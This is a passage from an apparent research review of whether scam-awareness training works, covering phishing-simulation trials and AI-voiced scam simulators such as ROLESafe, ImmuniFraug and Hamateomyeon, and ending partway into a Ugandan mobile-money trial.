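Robb and Wendel also concluded that the training helped against scammers posing as someone other than the SSA, such as Amazon. They report that trained people correctly judged an average of 4.03 of the five emails from other senders, against 3.61 in the comparison group. But the results for the individual emails add up to those averages only if one of the five is a genuine SSA message. Without it, the gain is about 0.3 of an email out of four. Most of that comes from a fake Red Cross appeal, which 63% of trained people and 42% of the comparison group recognised. A fake Amazon notice about a declined payment was recognised by 70% and 61%, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.058). The training probably carries over to Amazon scams, since a false sender's address gives the scammer away whoever he claims to be, but the evidence is weaker than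 Robb and Wendel's summary suggests.

The training did not detectably carry over to other channels. Trained people judged an average of 1.43 of two text messages correctly, against 1.46 in the comparison group. For two letters, the averages were 1.40 and 1.29, a difference that could be due to chance, even though the training had included a letter. Robb and Wendel point out that people had learned to inspect links and headers, but letters have neither, and most texting apps do not let people check them. Two texts make a weak test, and 94% of the comparison group already recognised the fake one, which left almost no room for improvement. Still, Robb and Wendel's explanation is convincing, and it suggests that email training would help even less with phone calls, which the experiments did not include, because calls have no headers and callers can fake the number on the screen.

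That is a serious gap, because criminals use whichever channel works. According to The Citizen's *Social Security Imposter Scams Surge as Fraudsters Target Seniors*, the FTC received more than 330,000 complaints about government impostors in 2025, 25% more than the year before, and such scams often begin with a call, a text or an email. Some combine channels, so someone who has learned to check links might find none in an email, call the number it gives and reach the scammer.

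Whether voice training would protect people against scam texts depends on what it teaches. Listening for flaws in a synthetic voice hardly works on calls and would be useless for texts. But a text from a "grandson" with a new phone number can contain the same hurry, secrecy and odd form of payment as a call, and stopping to contact him on the number you already had works against both. Voice training might therefore carry over better than email training did, because callers leave fewer technical clues and trainers have to teach the story and the response. This is only a prediction. The Center for Retirement Research's *People Can Spot a Scam After Seeing Fakes* treats it as an open question whether training with texts would work as well as training with emails, even though both are written.

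Teaching the story can also make people reject honest messages, as lists of warning signs do. *Alexa, What's a Phishing Email?* used a voice assistant to teach people how to spot phishing emails, then tested them on written emails. One participant rejected a genuine email from a mayor's office, reasoning that the sender was using authority. Ringing the office would have settled whether the email was genuine, which is a reason to spend more of the practice on how to respond than on scammers' techniques.

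### Recognising a scam when nobody asks

The main objection to all this evidence is that the participants knew to look for scams, whereas a real scammer gives no such prompt. Robb and Wendel asked people to sort real messages from fakes, and Roy and colleagues asked whether each scenario was a scam.

*Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* (Wang, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an inoculation video changes what people like, share and spend time on. Earlier research had shown that the video, which explains in about 90 seconds how emotional language can manipulate people, helps them identify manipulative posts when researchers ask them to. Across four experiments, about 3,800 people were told to browse a mock social media site as they normally would. Partway through the feed, they watched either this video or one on something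 harmless, such as bananas.

The video mostly did not reduce sharing of manipulative posts. When the feed contained real tweets, it made almost no difference. When the feed contained invented posts that used several kinds of manipulation, people shared the emotionally manipulative ones as much as before. The video reduced sharing only when all the manipulative posts were of the kind it had warned about, and then by just 0.16 standard deviations. That feed was the closest to an ordinary inoculation test. Once there were distractions, people did not apply what they had learned without a prompt. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, a meta-analysis, also found small effects, with inoculation improving how well people chose what to share by 0.18 standard deviations.

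Some of this does not apply to scams. The video was short and passive, and an emotional tweet is not necessarily manipulative, so people who kept sharing real tweets may not have been mistaken. The mixed feed is harder to discount because its posts were clear examples of manipulation. But people can scroll past a post without deciding anything about it, whereas a scammer eventually has to ask for money or information. A trainer can attach a rule to that moment, such as hanging up and ringing back whenever someone who has contacted you asks for money. To follow the rule, the woman would only have to notice that someone was asking her for money.

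Some evidence supports having people practise their response to scams instead of warning them about the danger. *When awareness is not enough*, a survey of Chinese university students, found that confidence in one's ability to deal with scams was more strongly linked to protective behaviour than awareness of the danger was. But this is a correlation, and the confidence may have been misplaced, as it was in Alberts and colleagues' experiment.

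The email program in Robb and Wendel's second experiment only partly addresses the objection. People did open the headers on their own initiative two weeks after a lesson of a few minutes, but they had been told to flag fraudulent messages. A better test would contact people who were not sorting messages, as the invented agency did in *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams*, but would also compare trained people with untrained ones.

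The best reply to the objection is to change the training. If people don't apply what they learned in calm conditions, trainers can use unannounced simulations, which give practice at noticing a scam as well as judging one. If the reply is right, people should learn more from a fake scam that catches them unprepared than from the same lesson at a time they chose.

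## Teaching people at the moment they are caught

Employers have used this method, called embedded training, for almost twenty years. Anyone who clicks on the link in their company's simulated phishing email lands on a debrief page with a short lesson, which explains that the email was a test, lists the warning signs, and asks them to report the next one. People who don't click usually get no lesson. Staff usually know that their employer runs such tests, but not when the next one will come.

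Ponnurangam Kumaraguru and colleagues proposed the method in 2007, reasoning that people learn by doing and that feedback works best straight after a mistake. Doctors have a similar idea, the "teachable moment". Bender, Horn and colleagues (2024), in *Phishing feedback*, cite research suggesting that a hospital stay is a good time to help someone stop smoking. They also describe a study of emergency patients who misused alcohol, in which counselling changed later behaviour twice as much when given within two days of the visit. Someone who has just clicked on a fake link should be similarly open to advice. In McGuire's terms, the click creates threat more vividly than a warning that careful people fall for scams too.

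### The UC San Diego Health trial

The most careful test of embedded training took place at UC San Diego Health, a large healthcare organisation in California. Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed the results. The trial covered 19,789 employees, each of whom received one fake email a month for eight months in 2023. The organisation used ten different emails and counted a click on the link as a failure. It also randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups, which determined what they saw after a click:

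- **Control:** an error page that did not mention phishing.
- **Generic static:** a page of tips on avoiding phishing.
- **Generic interactive:** an example of a phishing email, with questions to answer about it.
- **Contextual static:** a page of tips built around the email the person had just clicked on, with the warning signs highlighted.
- **Contextual interactive:** questions about the email the person had just clicked on.

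Each group started with about 3,950 people. Within each group, people received the emails in different orders, so that the researchers could separate the effect of a lesson from the effect of an easier email.

That precaution mattered because the choice of email affected clicks far more than the lessons did. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a notice about resetting their Outlook account, while 30.8% clicked on one about vacation policy. Averaged over the ten emails, 13.76% of the control group clicked, compared with 12.04% of the groups that got lessons, a difference of 1.7 percentage points. After adjusting for the email, the month and each person's earlier failures, the odds of clicking were 9.5% lower for people in the training groups. The benefit is probably real, but it is small. No kind of lesson stood out, as the four training groups all averaged between 11.9% and 12.2%.

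One reason is that few people read the lessons. People closed the page immediately in 37% to 51% of cases, depending on the group, though script-blocking software may account for some of these. More than half of the lessons lasted less than ten seconds, and only 24% of all lessons were completed, meaning the person reached the end and pressed a button. Fatigue doesn't explain this, because people completed about the same share of first lessons (23%) as later ones (24%).

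The other reason is that only people who click get a lesson, and passing one test is poor evidence that someone doesn't need teaching. About 10% of staff clicked in a typical month, but 56% clicked at least once over the eight months. Hundreds of people avoided seven emails and then clicked on the eighth.

UC San Diego Health also makes all its staff take an online security course every year. Those who had finished it in the past month clicked about as often as those who had last taken it more than a year before. Because everyone had to take the course, the comparison cannot show how often staff would have clicked without it, but it gives little reason to think the lessons would work if they were compulsory.

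### People who finish the lessons

Ho and colleagues found that, among people who received interactive lessons, those who had completed at least one had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later email than those who had completed none. But among people who received static lessons, each additional lesson completed was associated with 18.5% higher odds of clicking.

Comparing people who finished a lesson with those who didn't does not establish that interactive lessons work if people finish them, or that static ones do harm, because the organisation assigned the lessons at random but people chose whether to finish them. Suppose that a lesson teaches nothing and that 100 people click on a fake email. Twenty of them are conscientious, so they finish the lesson, and they have a 10% chance of clicking next time. The other 80 close the page and have a 20% chance. On average, the people who finished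 will click half as often as the others, although the lesson had no effect.

The apparent harm from static lessons could arise in a similar way. Someone can finish three lessons only by falling for three emails, so the people who have finished the most lessons are also among the easiest to fool. The researchers adjusted for the number of past failures, but that is a rough measure of susceptibility.

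Ho and colleagues argue that selection can't be the whole explanation, because people who finished static lessons should then have done better too. This is reasonable, but interactive lessons take more effort to finish. A reader can scroll to the bottom of a static page and press the button, while people had to work through the interactive lessons question by question. Those who did may have been unusually careful. The researchers leave the question open.

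Comparing the groups as the organisation assigned them avoids this problem, and it does not show that static lessons do harm. The two static groups clicked on 12.2% and 12.0% of emails on average, less than the control group. To find out whether finishing a lesson helps, an employer could give a random half of its staff a reason to finish, such as paid time, and compare everyone in that half with everyone in the other.

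Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, show that stable differences between people can easily be mistaken for an effect of training. They studied 19,341 university employees over 17 campaigns. Employees who had clicked on one fake email clicked on the next 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for everyone else. After adjusting for differences between people, the researchers estimated that a click raised the chance of another by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. At the lower estimate, differences between employees accounted for 85% to 90% of the apparent effect.

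People who spent at least 20 seconds on the lesson page were slightly more likely to click again than those who left within ten seconds. Hydari and colleagues suspect that a friendly page with no consequences teaches people that clicking is safe. This is possible, but everyone who clicked saw a lesson page, so the data can't show what they would have done without it.

The content of the page may matter. When a click led to a plain lesson page, it raised the chance of another click next time by 6.2 percentage points. The increase was only 0.1 points when the page explained the emotions or mental shortcuts that the email had exploited and urged people to report such emails. The university had not assigned the designs at random, so other differences between campaigns may explain the gap. Still, the result gives a bank some reason to use its debrief to explain the scam's pressure to hurry and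 keep quiet, and how to respond to it.

### One trial that helped and one that backfired

Bender and colleagues found a larger benefit at a health company in Florida. They sent 10,844 employees a fake email and then another two weeks later. Of those who fell for the first, a random half immediately saw a page of advice and the rest saw nothing. The second email fooled 40% of those who saw the advice and 50% of those who didn't.

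The ten-point figure describes only the 960 or so people who fell for the first email, while UC San Diego's 1.7-point figure covers everyone, including people who never clicked and so never saw a lesson. Across all the staff at the Florida company, the advice would have reduced failures by about 0.9 points, so the two trials' results are much closer than the headline figures make them look.

About 80% of the Florida company's staff ignored the first email. A week later, the company also sent half of them a message congratulating them on not falling for the test and asking them to report suspicious emails. Of those who got the message, 20% fell for the second email, compared with 22% of those who didn't. The effect is smaller, but it applied to far more people and so prevented more failures overall, about 1.6 points across the whole staff. A bank that debriefs only the customers it fools would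 miss this gain.

*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) found the opposite. Over 15 months, a large company sent eight fake emails to each of 14,733 employees. Half of them saw a lesson page whenever they did something dangerous after clicking, such as entering a password. That half clicked 3,593 times, compared with 3,087 for the other half, and took 2,730 dangerous actions, compared with 2,155, a difference of 27%.

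The researchers suggest that the page gave people a false sense of security. Of the survey respondents who remembered seeing it, 43% said it had made them feel safe, and 40% said the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some may have thought the company had stopped a real attack. This explanation is plausible, but the survey can't establish why the lessons backfired, because it took place after the experiment and only 151 of the 1,000 people invited completed it.

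In a recent replication, *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, Rozema and Davis (2025) studied 12,511 employees of a US financial technology firm. The trained group took a course of videos and a quiz before the test, instead of getting a lesson after a click, and half of them also did interactive exercises. Within three months, everyone received one fake email. Neither version of the course detectably raised or lowered clicking.

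But the control group had only 462 people, because the firm had to train nearly everyone to meet its legal obligations. With a group that small, the difference could be anywhere from about 2 points in favour of the training to 3.5 points against it, so the trial can't rule out a benefit as large as the one at UC San Diego Health. *Does Phishing Training Work?*, a poster apparently from an earlier stage of the same project, stated that interactive training had raised reporting of suspicious emails by 37%. In the full sample, 9.9% of the interactive group and 8.9% of the control group reported the test email, a difference that could be due to chance.

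| Trial | Fake emails per person | Average click rate with training | Average click rate without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 8, about a month apart | 12.0% | 13.8% |
| Bender and colleagues, people who fell for the first email | 1 more, two weeks later | 40% | 50% |
| Lain and colleagues, 15-month trial | 8, about two months apart | 6.1% | 5.2% |
| Rozema and Davis, course before the test | 1, within three months | 10.5% | 9.8% |

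The gap between emails may explain part of the pattern. Training helped most in the trial that tested people again after two weeks, a little when emails came monthly, and not at all when they came about two months apart. We would expect this if the lessons mainly made people more alert for a while. But the trials also differed in their emails, lessons and staff, so four results can't prove this explanation.

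The choice of emails can hide an effect of training or create the appearance of one. Rozema and Davis rated the difficulty of their emails on the Phish Scale, a measure from the US standards agency NIST that combines the number of giveaway signs with how well the message fits the recipient's work. People clicked on 7.0% of the easy emails and 15.0% of the hard ones, so a company could appear to make progress just by sending easier emails each month.

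For this reason, studies that follow the same staff over time without a control group are weak evidence. Hillman, Harel and Toch (2023), in *Evaluating Organizational Phishing Awareness Training on an Enterprise Scale*, found that failure rates fell over time, but Ho and colleagues point out that the study had no true control group. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) describes a company that sent staff a different fake email each month for a year and used the first round, before any training, as its baseline. Unless such a study accounts for how hard each email is to recognise as fake, clicks may fall because later emails were easier to spot.

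None of the trials in the table compared how trained and untrained staff treated genuine emails either, so some of the benefit at UC San Diego Health and in Florida may be due to response bias.

### A lesson or a reminder

If people close the page within seconds, the lesson may not be what helps them. Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, tried to find out what does. They worked with a Swiss company that sent 4,554 employees three fake emails over six weeks. Some people who entered a password got a lesson immediately, and some got one the next morning. Others got only an email warning that a second failure would mean compulsory training, and a control group got nothing.

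The lessons helped, but so did the warning email. Among people who failed at least once, 7.9% of the control group fell for all three emails, compared with 0.7% of those who got an immediate lesson and 1.5% of those who got only the warning. These percentages represent only about ten people in the control group and one or two in each of the others. The warning group clicked on fewer of the emails than the lesson group did. Compulsory training did not detectably help people who had failed twice.

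The researchers conclude that embedded training works by reminding people of the danger, and their interviews with 25 employees support this. Most had closed the page as soon as they realised it was a test. Even people who had fallen for all three emails knew the usual warning signs, but said they had been hurrying through a full inbox. However, the warning email also went to the employee's manager, so it was a threat as well as a reminder, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

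The lesson that arrived the next morning worked as well as the immediate one. This counts against the idea that people must learn in the seconds after a mistake, although a day's delay is still within the two days that the research on alcohol suggests. Waiting would let a bank debrief customers more gently. The bank has to tell a frightened customer immediately that her grandson is safe, but it could leave the detailed explanation until the next day, when she is calm and perhaps has her grandson with her.

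None of these trials shows whether people learn more from a lesson given just after they are caught out than from the same lesson at a time they chose. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign people to get the lesson either after a surprise test or by appointment, then test both groups without warning.

### From office email to a call at home

A bank that rings its customers with an AI voice has some advantages over an employer and some disadvantages. One advantage is that a small effect is worth more. If 1,000 employees receive a phishing email and 120 click instead of 138, the attacker probably still gets into the company's systems, because a single stolen password can be enough. Bank customers lose their own money individually, so each fraud prevented saves someone money. The reduction at UC San Diego Health was about an eighth of all clicks. A programme that cut customers'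 losses to fraud by an eighth, and not just their clicks in a test, would be well worth having if it cost little and did no harm.

People also have more reason to pay attention when their own savings are at stake. Ho and colleagues suggest that staff ignored the lessons because security is secondary for people using a computer to do something else. Bank customers who have agreed to take part presumably want to learn, and laboratory studies, which also rely on volunteers, have found larger benefits than workplace trials.

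Volunteers make a programme look better than it is. If the bank compares customers who signed up with those who didn't, it will have the same problem as comparing people who finished their lessons with people who didn't. To avoid this, it would have to call a random half of those who signed up and compare them with the other half. Even then, the result would apply only to the sort of people who sign up.

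A bank also lacks an employer's authority to make people take a course or to copy in their manager. Bender and colleagues describe an experiment by Kim and colleagues at a manufacturing company, where staff who fell for a fake email got a visit from the security team, temporarily lost access to the company network, had to write an explanation and were warned that their performance review might suffer. This cut failures on the next test by 25 points. A bank could hardly punish customers for falling for a simulated scam, so if workplace tests work partly through fear of consequences, that part of the effect won't carry over to bank customers.

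People at home also have fewer other defences. In the 15-month trial, some employees saw a warning above the fake emails and clicked about a third as often as those who saw none. No lesson had nearly as large an effect, though the warnings appeared only on test emails. About 10% of staff reports arrived within five minutes of an email's delivery, so a company could remove a real attack from other inboxes before most people saw it. Someone alone on the phone has no colleague to raise the alarm. This makes training more necessary at home, but it also suggests that a bank should compare simulated calls with a warning or a delay on unusual payments before spending money on the calls.

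The live conversation is the most promising difference. Ho and colleagues could not rule out that live instructors who explained each person's own mistake would do much better than a web page, but doubted that organisations could afford them. An AI voice makes this kind of teaching cheap. It can ask the woman why she believed the caller, answer her questions and have her practise hanging up and ringing her grandson. A scam call also gives her many more chances to stop than a single click does.

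However, a scam call may work in a way that a reminder can't counter. The Swiss employees fell for fake emails because they weren't paying attention, whereas Del Mastro was paying close attention for five hours. She needed a way to end the call or check the story while terrified. If embedded training mostly works by putting people on their guard, it may help less against a caller who frightens people who are already alert.

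The false sense of security could also be worse on the phone, because the woman hears a kind voice break in just as she is about to pay. If she concludes that the bank monitors her calls, she may be less careful with the next one. The debrief therefore has to make clear that the bank staged the call and that nobody would have interrupted a real scam call.

Workplace tests provide little evidence about calls like the one from the fake grandson. Rozema and Davis, in consultation with the firm's management, left family emergencies out of their test emails because such messages might distress staff. To prepare people for such a call, a bank would have to use the kind of scenario they left out.

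## Practising against an artificial scammer

Unlike a fake email, an AI system that plays the scammer can answer trainees' questions and try again when they refuse. Researchers and companies in China, Japan and South Korea have built such exercises and begun testing them with older people and students. In nearly all of these exercises, participants are told beforehand that the scam is simulated.

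### How the exercise works

In each system, a language model plays a scammer by following a prompt, a set of written instructions that applies throughout the conversation. *Experiencer, Helper, or Observer* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes ROLESafe, a system for older people in which OpenAI's GPT-4o sends text messages in an imitation of the Chinese chat app WeChat. The prompt contains an explanation that the exercise is educational, followed by an instruction to try to defraud an elderly person.

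Deng and colleagues limited the tricks the model could use so that they would know what they were teaching. They collected 103 cases of online fraud against older Chinese people from sources such as news reports, banks and the police, and drew up a list of tricks. In each conversation, the model had to use three of them and no others, in any order, depending on what the person said. In a conversation about money, for instance, it might promise high returns at low risk, claim to be a financial expert and offer an investment in housing for the elderly. The restriction also made the scammer less convincing. One participant said that it lacked the warmth of real scammers' language.

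In *ImmuniFraug*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) added speech to a simulator for students. Software turns the student's words into text, the model writes a reply, and a synthetic voice reads it out. The researchers chose a voice and a picture for each of ten common scams, with a deep, commanding voice for the fake police officer and a gentle one for the online lover. The screen can look like a phone call in progress.

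The conversation ends when the student refuses to go on, recognises the scam, types an exit word or reaches the five-round limit. The model then stops playing the scammer and gives a debrief that points out where the student was deceived or nearly deceived, explains how the scammer tried to win trust, and includes advice and a score out of 100.

An example from Yuan and colleagues shows how such rules can fail. A fake official told the trainee that an old student loan was about to damage their credit record. In their second reply, the trainee chose to express disbelief and hang up, but the scammer begged them to stay on the line and made two more attempts. The researchers' sample prompt for another scam tells the model to prevent "abrupt drop-offs" when people become suspicious, which may explain why the session continued. Real scammers plead too, but their victims can hang up. Since hanging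 up is what people most need to practise, a bank's version should let it end the call at once and count it as a success.

### Targets, helpers and observers

Deng and colleagues tested ROLESafe on 144 people aged 50 and over at a community centre in China. More than half were in their fifties and only five were 80 or older. Everyone first read a description of the tricks, with examples and advice. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of four groups:

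- **Targets** chatted with the AI scammer.
- **Helpers** chatted with an AI playing a possible victim, who repeated what a scammer had said and asked for advice. Helpers had to explain what was suspicious, because the prompt told the model not to accept vague advice such as "don't trust it".
- **Observers** read a finished chat between a scammer and a victim.
- **Readers**, the control group, did nothing more.

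People in the first three groups did this twice, once for a scam about money and once for one about health. After each topic, everyone read a new scam conversation and ticked the tricks they found in it from a list of six. The researchers scored the answers with a measure called F1:

F1 = 2 × (tricks correctly ticked) ÷ (tricks ticked + tricks present)

A perfect answer scores 1. If the conversation contains three tricks and someone ticks three, two of them correctly, the score is 4 ÷ 6, or 0.67. Someone who suspects everything and ticks all six options scores 6 ÷ 9, or 0.67 again. The test also contained no genuine conversations, so any gain could partly reflect greater suspicion.

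Targets and helpers both scored significantly higher than readers. Observers averaged higher than readers too, but that difference could be due to chance. The researchers' test statistic implies that a randomly chosen person from the three simulation groups would outscore a randomly chosen reader about 74% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference, which is a large gain from a few minutes of practice. The groups did not differ significantly in how confident they felt about spotting fraud, whereas the training that Alberts and colleagues tested raised confidence without improving judgement.

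However, the comparison favours the simulations because participants did them in addition to the reading. Helpers spent about 11 minutes in their two conversations and targets about six, while readers spent no extra time on the subject. The trial therefore shows that reading followed by practice beats reading alone, but not that practice beats spending the same time reading more examples. The observers, who did something close to that extra reading, ended up between the readers and the other two groups.

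Helpers had the highest average score, although the gap between them and targets could be due to chance. Deng and colleagues had expected helpers to learn from explaining things to someone else. They cite an AARP field experiment in which people who advised others against fraudulent telemarketing became less susceptible to it themselves. But helpers also saw more of the material. They met all three tricks in 90% of their conversations, compared with 35% for targets overall and 21% for targets on health scams.

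Targets saw less because they left. In 29 of their 66 conversations, they showed that they weren't interested, the model stopped pushing and the chat ended. In another 13, they broke off abruptly. One participant in the group said of scammers, "I don't even want to look at it." Leaving is the right response to a real scam, but it creates a problem for anyone who designs a simulation with the trainee as the target. The most careful trainees learn the fewest tricks if the AI scammer lets people go, but trainees never practise leaving if it holds on to them, as ImmuniFraug's did in the published example.

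The helper role avoids this problem, since a person has no reason to hang up on someone who wants advice. It might also be less frightening. The bank could ask the 78-year-old woman to talk a neighbour out of sending bail money before it tries the same story on her. But some helpers suspected that the "victim" was another scammer and refused to get involved. Others found the victim impossible to persuade, probably because the prompt told the model to keep expressing doubt so that helpers would explain more. Calmly talking a neighbour out of a payment also gives no practice at resisting a caller while frightened.

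A researcher sat with every participant, ready to end the session if the model departed from its instructions, but it never did. A few participants worried that someone was really trying to scam them, and the researcher could reassure them immediately. A bank couldn't provide that supervision for a hundred thousand customers. Deng and colleagues suggest that a second model could check each message before the trainee sees it, or that relatives or community staff could sit in.

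### One month later

About a month after the training, the researchers invited everyone back for another test with new conversations built on the same tricks. They had usable results from 84 people: 17 targets, 31 helpers, 17 observers and 19 readers. This time the groups did not differ significantly. The three trained groups scored about as well as they had a month earlier, but the gap had narrowed because the readers' scores had gone up. That rise could be due to chance.

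The first test may have taught the readers something, since it showed them two scam conversations and two lists of tricks. They may also have heard more about fraud in the meantime. Weaker readers dropping out can't explain the rise, because the researchers compared each person's score with their own earlier one. Dropouts could still have distorted the comparison between groups, since 31 of the 40 helpers returned but only about half of each of the other groups did.

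The bigger problem is the small number of people. If the researchers calculated their test statistic in the same way both times, someone from the simulation groups would now outscore a reader about 60% of the time. With so few readers left, the margin of error runs from roughly 46% to 75%, which includes both no advantage (50%) and almost all of the original advantage (74%). After a month, the trained groups were not clearly ahead of the readers, so the study doesn't show that the training lasted. Their advantage also didn't shrink by more than chance could explain, so the study doesn't show that the training decayed either. The researchers avoid strong claims about the cause.

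A larger trial could settle this if it also included people who took the test for the first time after a month. Comparing them with the readers would show how much people learn from the test alone.

### Hearing and seeing the scammer

Yuan and colleagues' trial of ImmuniFraug was much larger, with 846 Chinese undergraduates. A survey platform randomly assigned each student to one of the ten scams, and either to go through a simulation of it or to read an official article and a summary of a real case of the same kind of fraud. Both groups then took a test with eight multiple-choice questions. This comparison is fairer than the one in the ROLESafe trial because the simulation replaced the reading instead of adding to it.

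The simulation group averaged 35.60 and the reading group 34.73. After adjusting for scam type, age, gender and earlier experience of fraud, the estimated gain was 0.86 points (p = 0.026). This is about 0.15 standard deviations, roughly a third of the gain from Robb and Wendel's interactive email training, though the tests were different. If the scores follow a normal curve, a randomly chosen student from the simulation group would outscore one from the reading group about 54% of the time.

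The difference between the groups wasn't significant for any single scam, which isn't surprising with about 85 students for each. But the simulation group had the higher average on all ten scams, which would be unlikely if the simulation had no effect and nothing else separated the groups. The students may also have had little room to improve on the test, because 92% had already had some anti-fraud education.

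Dropout could still account for a gain this small. Of the 1,095 people who opened the study, 455 finished in the reading group and 391 in the simulation group. If the platform assigned people evenly and both groups lost the same share, chance would produce a split that uneven only about 3% of the time. Yuan and colleagues consider the losses comparable. But a conversation takes more effort than an article, so careless students, who would probably have scored badly, may have been more likely to abandon it. Their departure would raise the group's average and reduce the spread of its scores. The spread was much smaller in the simulation group (standard deviation 4.59 against 6.76), but the simulation might also have narrowed it by helping the weakest students most. The published results don't show which explanation is right.

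Students in the simulation group also rated statements about their intentions, such as being more vigilant in future, and gave them an average of 4.54 on a scale of 1 to 5. The reading group did not rate these statements, so it is unclear whether reading an article would have led to similar ratings.

Several of the 15 students interviewed said that speech made the exercise harder. One explained that a voice "doesn't give you much time to think", while others complained that the voice was mechanical. The time pressure supports the case for practising aloud, since a caller who demands an answer leaves less time to think than an email does. But the trial can't show how much speech added, because students could also take part by typing and the researchers did not compare the two groups.

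Yuan and colleagues tested students straight after the exercise but not later, and suggest delayed tests for future studies. They also acknowledge that their test measures knowledge more than behaviour under pressure. One student pointed out that a romance scammer builds trust gradually, which an experiment of a few minutes can't reproduce. Romance and investment scams, which cost older Americans far more than calls from fake relatives, are therefore harder to simulate than a single urgent call.

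### From an app to a surprise call

In South Korea, the fintech firm Thinkpool and several research partners built a scam simulator without waiting for a trial, with support from a government technology programme. It is called Hamateomyeon, a name that refers to a narrow escape from a scam. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Experiencing Financial Fraud with Generative AI*, it simulates twelve scams, from fake prosecutors and kidnapped relatives to cryptocurrency investments. Users can reply by text or voice under an invented identity, so they don't have to reveal anything about themselves.

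The newspaper's reporter played the owner of an expensive restaurant in Seoul. The AI scammer, posing as a famous singer's team, asked to book a party for 35 people. It also asked the owner to buy a particular wine in cash from a shop it recommended, and promised to repay the money at the restaurant. When the reporter hesitated, the scammer asked how anyone could trust the owner with important work if they couldn't be trusted with this. In the story, the owner transferred three million won. At the end, the app shows a prevention score and explains the scam and how to respond.

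About 30 people aged 55 and over tried the service at an event in June 2025, after a lecture on fraud. A 61-year-old participant reported trying not to fall for the simulated scam but feeling "like I couldn't help it". Thinkpool's head of research, Kim Jungmin, says that repeated exposure builds resistance even in people who recognise the scam. This is plausible and consistent with inoculation theory, but the event could not test it because it did not compare participants before and after, or with an untrained group.

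Woori Bank, a large Korean bank, has since added the service to its mobile banking app, mainly to help older customers. The Asia Business Daily's *Woori Bank Offers AI-Based Voice Phishing Prevention "Real-Life Simulation" Training Service* reports that the bank expects it to prevent mistaken transfers in a crisis. The announcement included no evidence for this, but the bank could test it by offering the service to a random half of its older customers first.

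Hamateomyeon's simulations are announced, but its developers also plan a version very similar to the call that the 78-year-old woman received. If a customer has consented, the AI could ring or text without warning and say, for example, that their daughter has been kidnapped.

Researchers in Japan have already tried a version of this in people's homes, although for another purpose. The technology company Fujitsu and Toyo University built their phone scam simulator with Amagasaki, a city in western Japan. *Proposal for Special Fraud Training Tools Utilizing Generated AI 1* explains that most earlier exercises had people listen to recordings of past crimes, which they could not answer. In the new tool, people talk with an AI trainer while a radar sensor measures their heart rate and breathing without contact. The feedback afterwards includes an estimate of their risk of being deceived.

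Katagiri, Ide and colleagues (2025) point out in *Prediction of Phone Fraud Risk Using Machine Learning through in-Home Experiments* that scammers can change their wording to get round software that analyses language, which is why Fujitsu was interested in bodily signals. In training, the sensors might also show someone who believes she stayed calm that her heart was racing when the caller mentioned the police.

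After 28 older people tried the tool, 81% of participants intended to take some precaution against fraud, according to *Preventing Phone Fraud by Victim Training Using Personalized Feedback for Behavioral Change* (2024). *Proposal for Special Fraud Training Tools Utilizing Generated AI 1* reports questionnaire results in which awareness of crime prevention was higher when people had feedback as well as the simulated call. This is consistent with the idea that people learn much of the lesson from the debrief. But these are small numbers, and people who have just taken part in a study are likely to say they will be careful.

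The quality of the feedback also depends on the accuracy of the risk estimate. To make that estimate, the developers needed data on older people being deceived, and none existed. According to Amagasaki City's description of the project, *ＡＩ×犯罪心理学で特殊詐欺対策*, they ran two trials to collect some and built a model with 11 factors, including breathing rate, age and suspicion, which was right 75% of the time. Ikeda, Ide and colleagues (2024), in *Proposal for Special Fraud Training Tools Utilizing Generated AI 2*, improved such a model by adding personality traits to the data from 29 older people. They then planned to confirm its effectiveness through training in a municipality.

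The project's final trial tested the sensors instead. In November 2024, the AI trainer rang the landlines of 22 older people at home while a sensor measured their reactions. Toyo University's *特殊詐欺検知AI、高齢者の自宅環境での実証実験に成功* (2025) reports that the software was at first only 66% accurate in detecting whether they were being deceived. Some participants became tense whenever an unknown number rang, and the software wrongly classified this tension as a sign of deception. Accuracy rose to 82% after the researchers corrected for personality, though they don't appear to have checked the correction on new people. The trial did not measure whether anyone became better at handling such calls.

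The study did show that an AI trainer can ring older people at home, which a bank would need to know. Its nervous participants are also a reason for caution. If an unexpected call makes some people's hearts race whatever the caller says, a surprise exercise will be harder on them than on others, and their fear won't reliably show how likely they are to pay a scammer.

### Recorded losses in Amagasaki

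None of these projects recorded whether the people who practised later lost money to criminals. The closest evidence is from Amagasaki, where recorded scams fell while the AI project was under way. Amagasaki City's *特殊詐欺認知件数が減少！尼崎市２４％減↓・兵庫県３４％増↑* (2025) reports 86 cases in 2024, down 24% from 113 in 2022, while cases in the surrounding prefecture rose by 34%.

The city's other measures could also explain that contrast. Over three years, it helped about 2,000 older households buy phones with features such as automatic call recording. Police officers visited older people at home, and the city, police and banks shared warnings about suspicious calls and watched nearby cash machines. Comparatively few people practised with the AI trainer. One public session had room for about 12 people, with ten minutes each. Even if the practice had worked perfectly for everyone who tried it, its effect on the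 city's total would have been tiny.

Recorded fraud cases fell from 113 in 2022 to 94 in 2023, but losses rose from 190 million to 216 million yen, according to figures that Amagasaki City published for the session. The average loss per case rose from about 1.7 million to 2.3 million yen.

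## Whether practice reduces the money people lose

Unlike Amagasaki's figures, a randomised trial that counts later losses can show what practice achieved. Bird and Mazer ran such a trial in Uganda with 27,162 users of mobile money, which lets people save, borrow and send money from a basic phone. Fraud is common there. In a 2025 survey they cite, 61% of people using digital finance said someone had tried to scam them in the past year. About 9% had fallen victim, and the average loss was $22.

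### A story on a basic phone

The training was an audio story called Beera Mubangule ("Be Ready") about Sarah and Robert, a couple who run a small business. Scammers ask them for a PIN, pose as their mobile money provider, and tell them they have won a prize. At critical moments the listener has to press a key to choose what the couple does, and then hears what happens. Listeners took 18 minutes on average.

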